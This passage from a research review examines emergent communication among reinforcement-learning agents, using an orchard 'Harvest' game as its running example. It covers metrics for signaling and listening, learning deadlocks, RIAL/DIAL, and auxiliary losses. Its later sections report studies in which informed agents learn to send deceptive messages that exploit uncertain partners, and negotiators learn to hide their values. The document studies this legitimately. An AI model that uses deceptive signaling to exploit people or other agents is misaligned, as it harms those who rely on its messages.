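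CIC depends on the weights p(m), which Lowe and colleagues' procedure takes from the sender's policy in that situation. In the patch example, A always sends a 3 when the patch is full, so the 3 gets all the weight and the formula gives zero even if B's action depends entirely on the symbol. Giving both symbols equal weight restores the full bit. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports that a high CIC is both necessary and sufficient for listening, but it isn't necessary when the sender is predictable and the weights come from the sender's policy.

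CIC in this form also measures only the effect on B's next action, so a symbol that makes B turn back twenty steps later may not affect the score. Lowe and colleagues suggested tracking the effects of a few sampled messages over a longer period, but left that to later work.

### Messages that predict actions and change nothing

Lowe and colleagues' main experiment shows that agents can send informative messages without heeding the ones they receive. Two agents play games with payoff tables like those in the harvesting examples, and both see all the payoffs. A randomly chosen agent sends a symbol, the other replies with one, and then both act at once. Different versions have 2, 4 and 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 and 10 symbols. The agents' interests overlap only partly, and the messages are cheap talk.

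The agents learned no code in games whose payoffs stayed the same from round to round. One of these games was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the waiting game between two harvesters. In that game, the agents ended up earning 1 each, the reward when both take, and their symbols carried no information about their actions.

The researchers then drew new random payoffs every round to make each agent less sure what the other would do. The messages now seemed to work. With two actions, speaker consistency was about 0.2 nats out of a possible 0.69, compared with 0.001 for random symbols. In a plot of one pair's policies, one agent was clearly signaling its next action.

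In 89 per cent of the test games with two actions, the listener ignored the message, in that changing the symbol had almost no effect on its action probabilities. With eight actions, this share rose to 99.9 per cent. The published figures for the causal influence of communication (CIC) have a minimum equal to the logarithm of the number of symbols, instead of zero. With four symbols, the minimum is 1.386 and the average was 1.408, so the actual influence was about 0.02 nats.

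If the agents were not responding to the messages, the symbols had no obvious reason to match the actions. To find out why they did, Lowe and colleagues retrained the agents under different conditions and measured speaker consistency again.

| Speaker consistency in nats | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Listeners always receive random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
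| No training of the message head | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages throughout training made no clear difference to how well symbols matched actions, even though a sender's symbol then could not affect anyone. Rewards hardly changed either. With two actions, agents earned 1.43 per game with the real channel and 1.42 with the scrambled one. Even a message head that never learned produced symbols that matched the actions. The match nearly disappeared only when separate networks produced the messages and the actions.

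The researchers attribute this to the shared layers. To choose well, a network has to group situations by the action they call for, and it has done so by its last shared layer. The message head takes its input from that layer, so even with random settings it will tend to give different symbols to situations in different groups, and the symbols will correlate with the actions by accident.

The accidental code wasn't useful to the listener. Lowe and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict an agent's action with and without its message, and leaving out the message barely reduced their accuracy. As in the patch example, both agents had seen the same information, in this case the payoff tables, which already made the opponent's action largely predictable.

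The pattern also appeared when agents played repeated games and remembered the last five rounds. Lowe and colleagues suspect it could arise wherever actions and messages share layers, though they don't claim it is common. The network Jaques and colleagues used in Harvest shares its layers this way, so a high speaker consistency there should be compared with that of an untrained message head.

### Classifiers and silenced channels

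Classifiers can mislead without such a comparison. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained one classifier to predict an agent's action from the message it sent and another to predict it from the messages it received, and used their accuracies as measures of signaling and listening. The accuracy on sent messages measures signaling if one subtracts the accuracy of always guessing the most common action. But the accuracy on received messages shows only that the messages correlate with the action. In the patch example, a classifier could predict B's action perfectly from A's symbol even if B ignored the symbol.

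*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) measures listening more directly. An agent decides once from its own observation and again after receiving messages, and listening is the rate at which it corrects a wrong decision. This requires knowing which decisions are wrong, but in Harvest, whether B should have left an apple uneaten may depend on whether someone else eats it ten steps later.

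Researchers also silence a trained group's messages and check whether its performance drops. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes this test on a small grid that agents could see in full. Replacing every message with 0 lowered the success rate from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent, which the paper presents as confirmation that the agents were using the messages. When agents saw only part of the grid, the rate fell from 31.9 to 30.3 per cent. Both drops are small. If the first two rates each came from 1,000 test episodes, for example, each could be off by about one percentage point through chance alone.

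A larger drop could also mislead. As Lowe and colleagues point out, neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike those they trained on, so an agent may fail on a row of zeros even if it never got any information from the messages. And if 0 is one of the ordinary symbols, the silenced agents still receive a message. Zhang and Emu therefore prefer to replace a message with a real one from another occasion. In Harvest, B would get a symbol that A had sent at some other moment, which keeps the symbols familiar and about as frequent as before but breaks their link with the present situation.

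### When agents coordinate without sharing a code

A message can pass all these tests and still mean different things to the agents that use it. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a sender sees a red or green light and signals a receiver in another room, which then opens or closes a switch. Each light has one right action, and both agents gain a point if the receiver takes it and lose a point otherwise. Neither agent is told which action is right for which light, the sender never sees the switch, and the receiver never sees the light. Over time, each agent plays both roles.

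After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward. The researchers then measured how often a sender, on hearing its own signal, would have done what the receiver did. The average over 1,000 repetitions was only 49 per cent. In about 40 per cent of the repetitions the sender would almost always have acted as the receiver did, and in another 40 per cent it almost never would have.

Suppose that red calls for opening the switch. A sends a 3 when it sees red and a 5 when it sees green, and B opens the switch on a 3. B uses the opposite code, sending a 5 for red and a 3 for green, and A opens the switch on a 5. Every round succeeds, even though the two agents give each signal opposite meanings when they send it. The learning rule did not link how an agent sends signals to how it interprets them, so each direction could settle on its own code.

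The mismatch mattered once a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward had recovered to only 0.80. Pairs that already shared a code adapted, and most of the failures came from pairs without a shared code. Groups of three that all played with one another from the start avoided the problem, with a match of 98 per cent. If A and B used opposite codes, C could not understand both with a single way of listening. The mismatches came back when the researchers kept two of the three apart during the first phase.

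The word "misunderstanding" is questionable here, since each receiver learns exactly which light the sender saw. The game is also an extreme case, because the agents have identical interests and observe almost nothing in common. On the Harvest channel, B can tell the senders apart, so it could learn one code for A and another for C without any loss. But a researcher who pooled the symbols of all senders might then find no pattern in them, so researchers should compute every measure separately for each sender and listener. A new agent joining the orchard would have to learn each code from scratch.

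### A test for harvesting intentions

To show that symbols tell others what the sender will do, a researcher has to establish that they reveal something about its later harvesting that listeners couldn't already tell. Let h record whether A picks from a certain patch in the ten steps after B receives A's symbol. Let v be what is already in view, namely A's position, its recent moves and the apples left in the patch. The quantity of interest is

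I(m; h | v) = H(h | v) − H(h | v, m)

which is how much the symbol reduces the uncertainty about A's harvesting once v is known. Suppose that agents in A's position, beside a patch like this one, go on to harvest it 80 per cent of the time. After a 3, which A sends three times out of four, the figure is 95 per cent, and after a 1 it is 35 per cent. The uncertainty falls from 0.72 bits to 0.45, so the symbol adds 0.27 bits. If the figure were 80 per cent after both symbols, it would add nothing, however well the symbols matched A's harvesting across the whole orchard.

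In practice v has too many possible values to count, so the researcher would train two classifiers, one on v alone and one on v plus the symbol, and compare their predictions on new episodes. Ideally, v should include the whole patch, even the parts that B can't see. Otherwise a symbol that indicates apples would be mistaken for a statement of intent, since A is more likely to harvest where apples remain.

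*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes similar tests for another game, run on 10,000 new episodes after training. They include a conditional measure like this one, changes to the sender's state to see whether its message changes, and controls that pair agents that had not trained together. The target for the conditional measure was below 0.01 bits, to show that messages depended only on the sender's state. In Harvest, a symbol that reveals intentions should score clearly above zero and above an untrained message head.

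Even when the score is high, A's symbol may predict its harvesting only because B reacts to the symbol. If B leaves whenever it receives a 3, A may harvest the patch because B has gone, whatever A was going to do before B left. The researcher can check this by delivering a substitute symbol to B and testing whether the symbol A sent still predicts A's harvesting.

The same substitution tests whether B listens. The researcher copies the game at the moment a symbol arrives, with B's view and memory unchanged, and gives B the real symbol in one copy and the substitute in the other. The researcher then runs each copy many times for several steps, because a change of plan may not show in B's next move. The direction of the change in B's behavior matters as well as its size. When Toquebiau and colleagues fed their agents a message that prey was to the north, the agents became more likely to move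 north, as one would expect if they understood it. In Harvest, if A signals that it will spare the patch, B might spare it too or take the apples that A leaves. Both would count as listening, but the second would give A a reason to stop sending the signal.

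## Why can a channel stay unused even when talking would pay everyone?

In tests like these, sometimes no agent uses the channel, even in games where a working code would earn every agent more. This can happen without conflicting interests because an agent that learns to send gains nothing until another has learned to listen, and vice versa.

### A deadlock between sender and listener

Take the game in which one of two patches holds apples, only A knows which, and both agents earn a point if B goes to the right one. Let A have two symbols. It sends a 3 with probability ½ + x when the apples are in the north and ½ − x when they are in the south. B goes north with probability ½ + y after a 3 and ½ − y after a 5. If the patches are equally likely to hold the apples, the average payoff is

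½ + 2xy

A perfect code has x = y = ½ and earns 1. At the start of training, both numbers are close to zero. Raising x slightly adds 2y times the increase to the payoff, and raising y adds 2x times the increase, so each agent's incentive to learn depends on how much the other has already learned. With x and y both at 0.05, the channel adds 0.005 points per game, and it would take about 40,000 games to distinguish that gain from chance. If B happens to lean the other way, with y at −0.05, the payoff falls below ½ and A has a reason to make its symbols more random. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) explains that a useful message earns the sender a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns not to send it again.

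In this version the agents should get out of the deadlock eventually, since any small lean gives the other agent something to learn from. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that in some tasks a small lean isn't enough. Suppose the apples are in the north 60 per cent of the time. Without messages, B does best by always going north. If A's symbol matches the right patch 55 per cent of the time, B should still always go north, because even after a 5 the apples are more likely to be there. B gains by listening only if the symbol matches more than 60 per cent of the time. But as long as B ignores the symbols, A gets the same reward whatever it sends, so nothing raises the match rate above 50 per cent.

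Listening too early also lowers B's reward. If B follows random symbols, it finds the apples 50 per cent of the time instead of 60. B's network therefore learns to stop responding to the symbols before they acquire a meaning.

Rewards for exploration can make this worse. Researchers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping probabilities spread out, so that an agent doesn't settle on one choice too soon. For the message head, this bonus is largest when symbols are picked uniformly at random. In the game with equally likely patches, if the bonus applies to both the symbols and B's moves with weight β, slight preferences grow only when β is less than half the reward for a right choice. This condition is easy to meet when one symbol decides a whole point. In a long game where a symbol is worth a hundredth of a point on average, a weight of 0.03, which Eccles and colleagues used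 in one of their tasks, would be enough to make the symbols random again.

### Changing partners and late rewards

All the agents are learning at once, so a partly learned code is unreliable. Suppose B has begun to go north after a 3. A is still learning to harvest, which changes the layers that its message head shares with its action policy, and A may start to send a 3 in different situations. B then loses reward by doing what used to work. Foerster and colleagues had a related problem when training with Q-learning, which normally stores old experience and reuses it. They had to turn off this reuse because experience with earlier versions of the other agents could mislead the learner.

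Reward also arrives long after the message. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* attributes the difficulty of crediting the right messages to the sparse and noisy reward signal. This problem should be acute in Harvest. Suppose that A's symbol leads B to spare a cluster of three apples. B gives up an apple at once, so its first feedback for heeding the message is a loss. The benefit, faster regrowth nearby, shows only much later. By then, A and every other agent have each sent dozens of other symbols, and the learning algorithm has no direct way to tell which of them mattered. Discounting also makes those later apples count for less.

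Early in training, while the agents are still too unskilled to empty the orchard, as in the first phase that Perolat and colleagues described, a message about restraint is useless even to an agent that understands it perfectly. By the time overharvesting becomes a problem, the agents may already have learned to ignore the channel.

### RIAL and DIAL

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of learning a code. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is another action. Each agent's network separately estimates the future reward from each move and from each symbol. The agent usually picks the highest-rated move and symbol, sometimes chooses at random, and corrects its estimates using the reward that follows. The plain channel in Harvest uses the same idea.

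In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the agents train almost as if they were one network. A's message is a real number that goes straight into B's network. When B's estimate of future reward is wrong, the training procedure calculates how the error would have changed if the number had been slightly higher or lower. It passes this result, called a gradient, back through the channel and uses it to adjust A's network. A therefore learns in which direction to change its message, whereas under RIAL it learns only what reward followed the symbol it sent. Noise on the channel pushes the numbers toward two extremes during training, so the agents can send an ordinary 0 or 1 afterwards.

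The researchers showed why this matters with a small example. The sender and receiver each see a separate random bit, and the receiver's action wins or loses a point depending on both bits. Until the receiver uses the messages, every message earns the sender an average of zero, so RIAL has no basis for preferring one. DIAL's corrections also depend on what the receiver saw and did, so they don't average to zero. This requires the receiver's network to react to the message in some way, which a network with random initial settings normally does.

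One test game was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner can leave the bulb on or off, and can announce that everyone has visited the room. All the prisoners gain a point if the announcement is true and lose one if it is false. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that each had their own network did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, exchanged one bit per step, and had to guess each other's digit at the fifth step. RIAL failed to learn the game, while DIAL produced a binary code for the digits.

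Self-interested harvesters would have little reason to accept DIAL's training procedure. It uses the inside of agent B's network to work out how B's estimates respond to agent A's messages, then changes A's network to reduce B's errors. When all agents share one reward, as they did in these games, this harms none of them. But if each harvester keeps its own apples, a better-informed B may take apples that A could have had, and A would do better to refuse the change. B would also have to expose information that could help A manipulate it. Eccles and colleagues object that passing gradients between agents effectively treats them as a single entity. Training with DIAL can show that a useful code exists and that the networks can represent it, but not that separate agents would find it.

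The best results of Foerster and colleagues also relied on all the agents using copies of one network, so what one agent learned about the code, the others learned too. Harvesters with separate networks don't have this advantage.

### Two losses that get the channel into use

Eccles and colleagues kept the agents separate, as in plain RIAL, and added a loss (a quantity that training is meant to reduce) for each side. One loss pushes the sender to make its messages depend on its situation, and the other pushes the listener to respond to them. Both apply even before the other agent has learned its role.

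Let τ be everything the sender has seen and done so far. The mutual information between its symbol m and τ is H(m) − H(m | τ), where H is entropy. It is highest when the sender uses all its symbols equally often overall but always sends the same one in a given situation. Training on this quantity directly gave poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suspect that gradients become infinite at the best policies, and that training can't move gradually from one rigid code to another. They minimised this instead, averaged over situations:

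L_signal = −λH(m) + (H(m | τ) − H_target)²

The first term, weighted by λ, rewards variety across situations. The second keeps the randomness within each situation close to a target, typically about half the maximum. With two symbols, an agent at that target sends its preferred one about 89 per cent of the time.

For the listener, let τ be its own history and τ′ the same history without any of the messages. The loss is

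L_listen = −Σₐ |π(a | τ) − π̄(a | τ′)|

where π is the listener's policy and π̄ predicts its action probabilities without the messages. The researchers fitted this prediction with a further loss during training. If B harvests with probability 0.9 after a 3 and 0.1 after a 5, and the symbols are equally common, π̄ gives ½ and the sum is 0.8. If B ignores the symbols, the sum is zero.

Neither formula contains the reward from the game. A harvester could satisfy the first by reporting which way it is facing, and the second by walking away from good apples whenever it receives a 5. Eccles and colleagues warn that most policies that do well on these losses earn little reward, and that most ways of responding to messages are actively unhelpful. They intended the losses only to get the agents to start using the channel, so that ordinary reward could then shape a useful code.

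The experiments used two tasks, with 50 training runs for each condition. In the first, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees another digit and must name the sum of the two. Both get a reward of 1 if the answer is right. Without messages, the best possible average reward is 0.1, and a run counted as good if its average ended above 0.2.

The second task, Treasure Hunt, is closer to a harvesting game. Two agents move through tunnels on an 18 × 24 grid for 500 steps, each seeing only a 5 × 5 area. One agent can easily find the treasure but never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search four tunnels. Both earn a point when the second agent collects the treasure, and new treasure then appears. A run counted as good if it ended above 13 points, the best result in 50 runs without a channel.

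| Added losses | Digit sum, good runs | Treasure Hunt, good runs | Treasure Hunt, average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signaling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The digit task also gave direct evidence of the deadlock. At intervals during training, the researchers calculated how much the listener could gain by making the best use of the current messages, and how much the speaker could gain by choosing the best messages for the current listener. Without the added losses, both possible gains stayed low throughout. With the listening loss, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the signaling loss, the order was reversed. So once either agent began to use the channel, the other could gain by learning to use it too.

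The entropy bonus does not seem to be the main cause in these tasks. In the digit task, the researchers tried bonuses from zero upward, and none led plain agents to use the channel. In Treasure Hunt, they set the message bonus to zero, yet most runs with plain agents still failed.

They also tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, as Jaques and colleagues had done. None of the 50 digit runs succeeded, and results in Treasure Hunt did not improve significantly on those with a plain channel. Their explanation for the digit task is that the most influential symbol for a given listener need not depend on what the speaker sees. They then changed the listening loss to count only the latest message instead of all earlier ones. This did not improve on the baseline, which suggests that a listener may need to combine messages over time.

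The successful agents in Treasure Hunt did act on the messages. The researchers took the run with the median reward among those with both losses and, after 100 steps, replaced every message with the symbol most closely linked to one tunnel. The searching agent then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101. The losses got the agents in this run to communicate but did not lead them to the best code. The finder reported only whether treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the other three.

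The added losses don't always achieve even that. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, tested them in a game where two agents each see a photograph from one of ten categories and have five steps to tell each other its category. Agents that learned their messages from reward stayed near the level of random guessing, with or without the added losses. Lin and colleagues also say the losses need a lot of tuning for each task.

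### When agents must first find the channel

Sometimes agents can communicate only from certain places. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze where a receiver must choose between two exits and only the sender knows which is right. The sender can tell the receiver only when both are in working phone booths. The right exit earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 0.5, so guessing earns 0.25 on average. Every standard method the paper tested ended at that average, including one with a reward for influence and two that used information about the whole maze during training.

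Their own method first rewarded the sender for reaching places where its actions could change what the receiver observes, and then used DIAL to learn a code. It did much better than guessing, but only with both parts. The senders in the failed runs apparently never reached the booth, so those agents never got to the stage of learning a code. This result is less relevant to Harvest than the others are, because Harvest's channel works everywhere.

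### Recent tests of the learning problem

Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that whether agents learn to communicate can depend on what the sender earns. In their simplest game, one of two agents finds out whether "left" or "right" is correct, and each then picks a side. When both earned a point only if both were right, agents that learned messages from reward developed useful communication, though more slowly than with the researchers' own method. When each earned a point for its own correct choice, the agents weren't competing, but the informed agent gained nothing by helping and so had no reason to prefer one message to another. These agents did no better than a pair without a channel.

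In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, the newest and most careful test of the failure to learn, Chauhan and Bera (2026) asked whether learned codes fail because the channel is too narrow. Hand-designed messages had beaten learned ones in an earlier comparison in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, but that result couldn't settle the question because the learned messages had only one bit per step, while the designed ones were vectors of continuous numbers. Chauhan and Bera gave both kinds of sender exactly four symbols.

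In their main task, two simulated robot arms hold a bar and must carry it to one of four targets. One agent sees the target and can send a symbol. The other sees neither the target nor the bar. For the scripted sender, the researchers fixed each symbol's meaning in advance. The table gives the average success rate over 25 training runs per condition.

| Sender | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.94 |
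| Learned, starting from networks trained with the scripted sender | 0.86 |
| Learned with RIAL | 0.69 |
| Learned with the researchers' own channel | 0.56 |
| None | 0.49 |

The difference between 0.56 and 0.49 is well within chance. The scripted sender's result shows that two bits are enough. The second row shows that a sender can learn a useful code on the researchers' channel and keep it through further training, once it has a partner that already listens. Chauhan and Bera conclude that reinforcement learning fails to find the code in the first place.

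As they acknowledge, some of the improvement in the rescue may have nothing to do with the listener, because the agents in the second row also inherited the skill of carrying the bar and had twice as much training in total. All of the runs also used one family of learning algorithm. But the argument from the scripted sender doesn't depend on the rescue, since the agents in that test started from scratch and had the normal amount of training.

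The other two tasks make the failure look less general. When a drone had to tell a ground vehicle where to drive, and the vehicle couldn't find out in time any other way, the pair succeeded 98 per cent of the time using a learned code. When two humanoid robots carried a box by fixed handles, they succeeded almost every time without messages, apparently because each could sense where the other was going. Learning failed where messages would help but the agents could often manage without them. Researchers can also stop training too soon. The agents sent only one symbol for about the first 2 million steps, and a success rate that looked stuck at 38 per cent reached 98 per cent by 13 million.

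### What carries over to Harvest

None of these experiments used Harvest, and nearly all the results come from cooperative tasks, in which the agents share a reward or gain by helping one another. Most of the experiments had only two agents. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) notes that RIAL, DIAL and another early method, CommNet, were also tested in fully cooperative games with few agents.

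The deadlock doesn't depend on a shared reward, and individual rewards should make it harder to escape. In the two-patch game, suppose A earns s points instead of 1 when B chooses correctly. A small increase in x now raises A's payoff by only 2sy times that increase. At s = 0, A gets no reward from which to learn to signal, even if B listens perfectly, as in the second version of Yoshida and Taniguchi's game. In Harvest, A may benefit when B spares a patch, but the apples grow back later and any agent may pick them, so s is probably small. If B's better choice leaves A with fewer apples, s is negative, and learning is no longer the only obstacle.

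Harvest also resembles the tasks where learning went badly. An agent can collect plenty of apples by acting on what it sees, so it usually has a reasonable move without any message, as B does when the apples are more often in the north. With five agents, each also receives symbols from four others. These symbols are all close to random at first, and the agent may have to learn a separate code for each sender.

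The added losses are the easiest remedy to transfer to other settings because they require neither access to another agent's network nor a shared reward. But Eccles and colleagues tested them only in fully cooperative tasks, and they warn that in other tasks both signaling and listening can make an agent easier to exploit. They suspect this danger may be limited because the losses mainly help agents start using the channel.

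An unused channel in Harvest could therefore result from the learning problem, from the agents' incentives, or from both. To separate the two, researchers could borrow Chauhan and Bera's method. They would script A's symbols to report which patches still have apples, train the other agents until they act on the reports, and then let A learn its own symbols while it is rewarded only for the apples it picks. If A keeps sending useful reports, its incentives were adequate, and the obstacle was that no other agent had learned to listen. If A's symbols become random again or misleading, a better learning method alone would probably not have kept the channel in use.

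## What do learned channels do when agents' interests conflict?

Harvesters that share a patch have partly conflicting interests, and several research groups have trained agents to send messages in small games where the same is true. These games are much simpler than an orchard, so researchers can set the amount of conflict directly and see when the messages stop carrying information.

### How much conflict a code can survive

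In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) set out to disprove the belief that competing agents can't learn to communicate with standard methods. Their main game is a circular version of Crawford and Sobel's problem. The sender's target is a random point on the circle, and the receiver's target is a fixed angle further round. The sender sees its target and sends a symbol. The receiver then picks a point, and each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its own target. When the angle is 0°, the agents want the same thing, and when it is 180°, whatever one gains the other loses.

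If the receiver ignores the symbols, both agents are 90° off on average. If it learns exactly where the targets are, it reaches its own target and the sender is off by the fixed angle between the two. Honest reports therefore benefit the sender only when that angle is below 90°. The trained agents came close to this pattern. They still communicated when their interests partly conflicted, but less information passed between them as the angle grew, and almost none did from 120° upward.

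Equilibrium theory predicts less communication than this. At any angle above zero, the sender can pull the receiver toward its own target by naming a point further back, and the receiver can learn to correct for that. In the earlier example of reports about a patch, vague reports stopped this cycle of adjustment, but only because the range for "above 0.3" was wider than the range for "below 0.3". On a circle, each range would have to be wider than the one before it all the way round, which is impossible, so no fixed code is stable. The agents were presumably exchanging information while each was still adjusting to the other. This casts doubt on Garrido-Merchán's claim that a code outside equilibrium won't last through training.

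In Harvest, the angle would grow during an episode as the patches thin out. A code that agents learned early in the episode might therefore later become useless or a way to mislead others.

### Negotiators that hide what they want

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known negative result. Two agents had to divide a pool of items, and each knew only what the items were worth to itself. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's proposal. If time ran out first, neither got anything.

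The researchers tested two channels. One showed each agent the other's actual proposals, so the game fixed what a message meant. The other carried symbols that had no fixed meaning and did not bind the sender. Selfish agents, rewarded only for their own share, made good use of the proposals but not of the symbols. Prosocial agents, rewarded for what both agents received, learned to use both channels, and *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes their use of the symbols as meaningful.

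The selfish agents may have failed either because they didn't find a code that would have helped them both, or because at least one of them was better off keeping its values secret. Secrecy can help a negotiator. Suppose A makes the final offer on how to split ten apples, and B would accept as few as two. A will offer two if it knows this, but may offer five to be safe if it doesn't, so B gains by keeping its minimum secret.

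Noukhovitch and colleagues returned to this game and could not reproduce the earlier result with the symbol channel, which makes the contrast between selfish and prosocial agents less certain. They then gave the agents a much easier way to communicate, in which each could either reveal its values or hide them without having to invent or decipher a code. One of the two selfish agents learned to hide its values, and the difficulty of finding a code can't explain that.

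The researchers then changed the rule for how a negotiation ends, and selfish agents began to communicate. They conclude that in this game communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. The change also shows that the outcome is sensitive to details unrelated to the channel. In Harvest, comparable details would include how fast apples regrow, how many agents can reach a patch, and what the beam does.

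One reason talking should be harder in a negotiation than in a harvest is that the pool of items has a fixed size. Negotiators can still gain by giving each item to whoever values it more, but harvesters have more to gain from an agreement because restraint makes an orchard's pool grow. However, the game carries out whatever negotiators agree on, an advantage that harvesters lack.

### Deception in a public goods game

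A channel that agents use may still harm some of them. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, studied a game in which each agent has four coins and either keeps them or puts them all into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a number f and divides it equally among all agents, including those that put nothing in.

With two agents, each gets back f/2 for every coin it contributes, so it gains by contributing when f is above 2 and loses when f is below 2, whatever the other does. When f is 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent earns 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if neither does, but an agent that keeps its coins while the other contributes earns 7. When f is 0.5, contributing reduces the pair's total earnings.

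Each game lasted one round, with f drawn from 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Some agents saw f exactly. Others saw it with random error, and some of these also had a statistical model to estimate its likely value. In some conditions, agents could send a symbol before choosing whether to contribute. The table shows the percentage of games in which they contributed, averaged over 80 training runs, first without messages and then with them.

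| | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 2.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both informed | 0 → 8 | 2 → 32 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 95 |
| Both uncertain, with the model | 0 → 18 | 16 → 65 | 76 → 92 | 98 → 99 |
| One informed: the informed agent | 0 → 9 | 1 → 17 | 100 → 89 | 100 → 90 |
| One informed: the uncertain agent, without the model | 17 → 95 | 36 → 96 | 61 → 97 | 80 → 97 |

When both agents were uncertain, messages raised contributions in the dilemma from 16 to 65 per cent. If the four values of f are equally common, the rates in the table imply that each agent gained about 0.4 coins per game from the channel.

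When only one agent was informed, it alone could send messages. It gained from the other's contribution at every value of f, so it always had a motive to make the other believe that contributing paid, just as a harvester might always want others to believe that a patch is empty. Without messages, the uncertain agent used its blurred view of f to contribute more often when contributing paid. With messages, it contributed at least 95 per cent of the time even when f was 0.5, where the informed agent nearly always kept its own coins. By the same arithmetic, messages raised the informed agent's average payoff from 7.5 to 8.7 coins and lowered the uncertain agent's from 7.5 to 6.9.

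Orzan and colleagues call this deception and found that the informed agent's actions did not match its messages. Noukhovitch and colleagues draw a similar line between communication and manipulation. Measuring influence alone would miss the difference, because an exploited listener also changes its behavior in response to messages. Comparing the listener's payoff with what it earned before the channel existed reveals the difference.

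The uncertain agent could have avoided losing coins by ignoring the symbols. It may not have learned to because Orzan and colleagues trained their agents with the signaling and listening losses of Eccles and colleagues, and the listening loss favors reacting to symbols even when the reaction costs the listener coins. Retraining the agents without the listening loss, or removing it once they use the channel, would show how much of the deception depends on it. The statistical model offered some protection, as the channel then cost the uncertain agent only about 0.1 coins per game.

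The added losses may also account for some of the apparent cooperation. When both agents know that f is 1.5, contributing costs an agent one coin no matter what the other does, and no message can change that in a one-round game. Yet with the channel, informed agents contributed 32 per cent of the time. They also contributed slightly less often in the games where contributing was best for them. The channel would produce both changes if it simply made the agents less responsive to f.

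The results with three agents were similar. When f was 3.5, contributing was still the best choice for each agent, but messages cut informed agents' contributions from 95 to 33 per cent. Averaged over the six values of f in that version, each informed agent earned about 2.5 fewer coins per game with the channel. Among three uncertain agents with the statistical model, messages raised contributions from 1 to 73 per cent when f was 0.5, where every contribution made the group poorer, and lowered them from 97 to 82 per cent when f was 5.5, where contributions were worth most. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving about 0.07 coins per agent per game. A higher rate of cooperation is therefore a poor measure of success here, as it would be in an orchard where agents leave ripe apples to go to waste.

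The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), keeps both main conclusions. Communication can raise cooperation when all agents are equally uncertain, and informed agents learn to deceive when only some agents are uncertain. The second conclusion seems more relevant to Harvest, where an agent beside a patch knows its condition and an agent still on its way does not. Harvest agents swap these roles as they move around, but agents in the one-round game never did. A harvester that had often been the one on its way might learn to distrust reports from agents already at a patch.

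Whether agents benefit from lying may also depend on which agents they meet. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated 2,500 agents that could signal cooperation before deciding whether to help a partner at a loss to themselves. One of the eight available strategies was to signal and then refuse. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed, and letting agents occasionally adopt a random strategy helped only trivially. Cooperation could survive when each agent interacted with about four fixed neighbors, because cooperators formed clusters. These agents copied more successful neighbors instead of learning from their own rewards, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. If it does, walls that keep the same few harvesters together could encourage honest signaling more than a better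 channel would.

### Messages that change the reward

Researchers can also replace cheap talk with messages that change the receiver's reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compares RIAL with two such methods, acknowledgment tokens and gifts.

In the basic token scheme, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its partner a token, which adds 1 to the partner's reward. The partner then checks whether it is also doing at least as well as it expected, counting the token. It sends back a response worth +1 if it is and −1 if it isn't. The learning algorithm treats these amounts like rewards from the game.

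In the waiting game, for example, two harvesters that both wait earn 5 each: 3 from the game, 1 from the other's token and 1 from the response. If A takes the apples instead, it earns 4 and sends a token, which raises B's reward from 0 to 1. B is used to getting at least 3, so it responds with −1 and sends no token. A ends up with 3, so it no longer gains by taking the apples.

A gift also adds 1 to the receiver's reward. In one version the giver loses 1, and in the other it can give at most ten gifts per episode.

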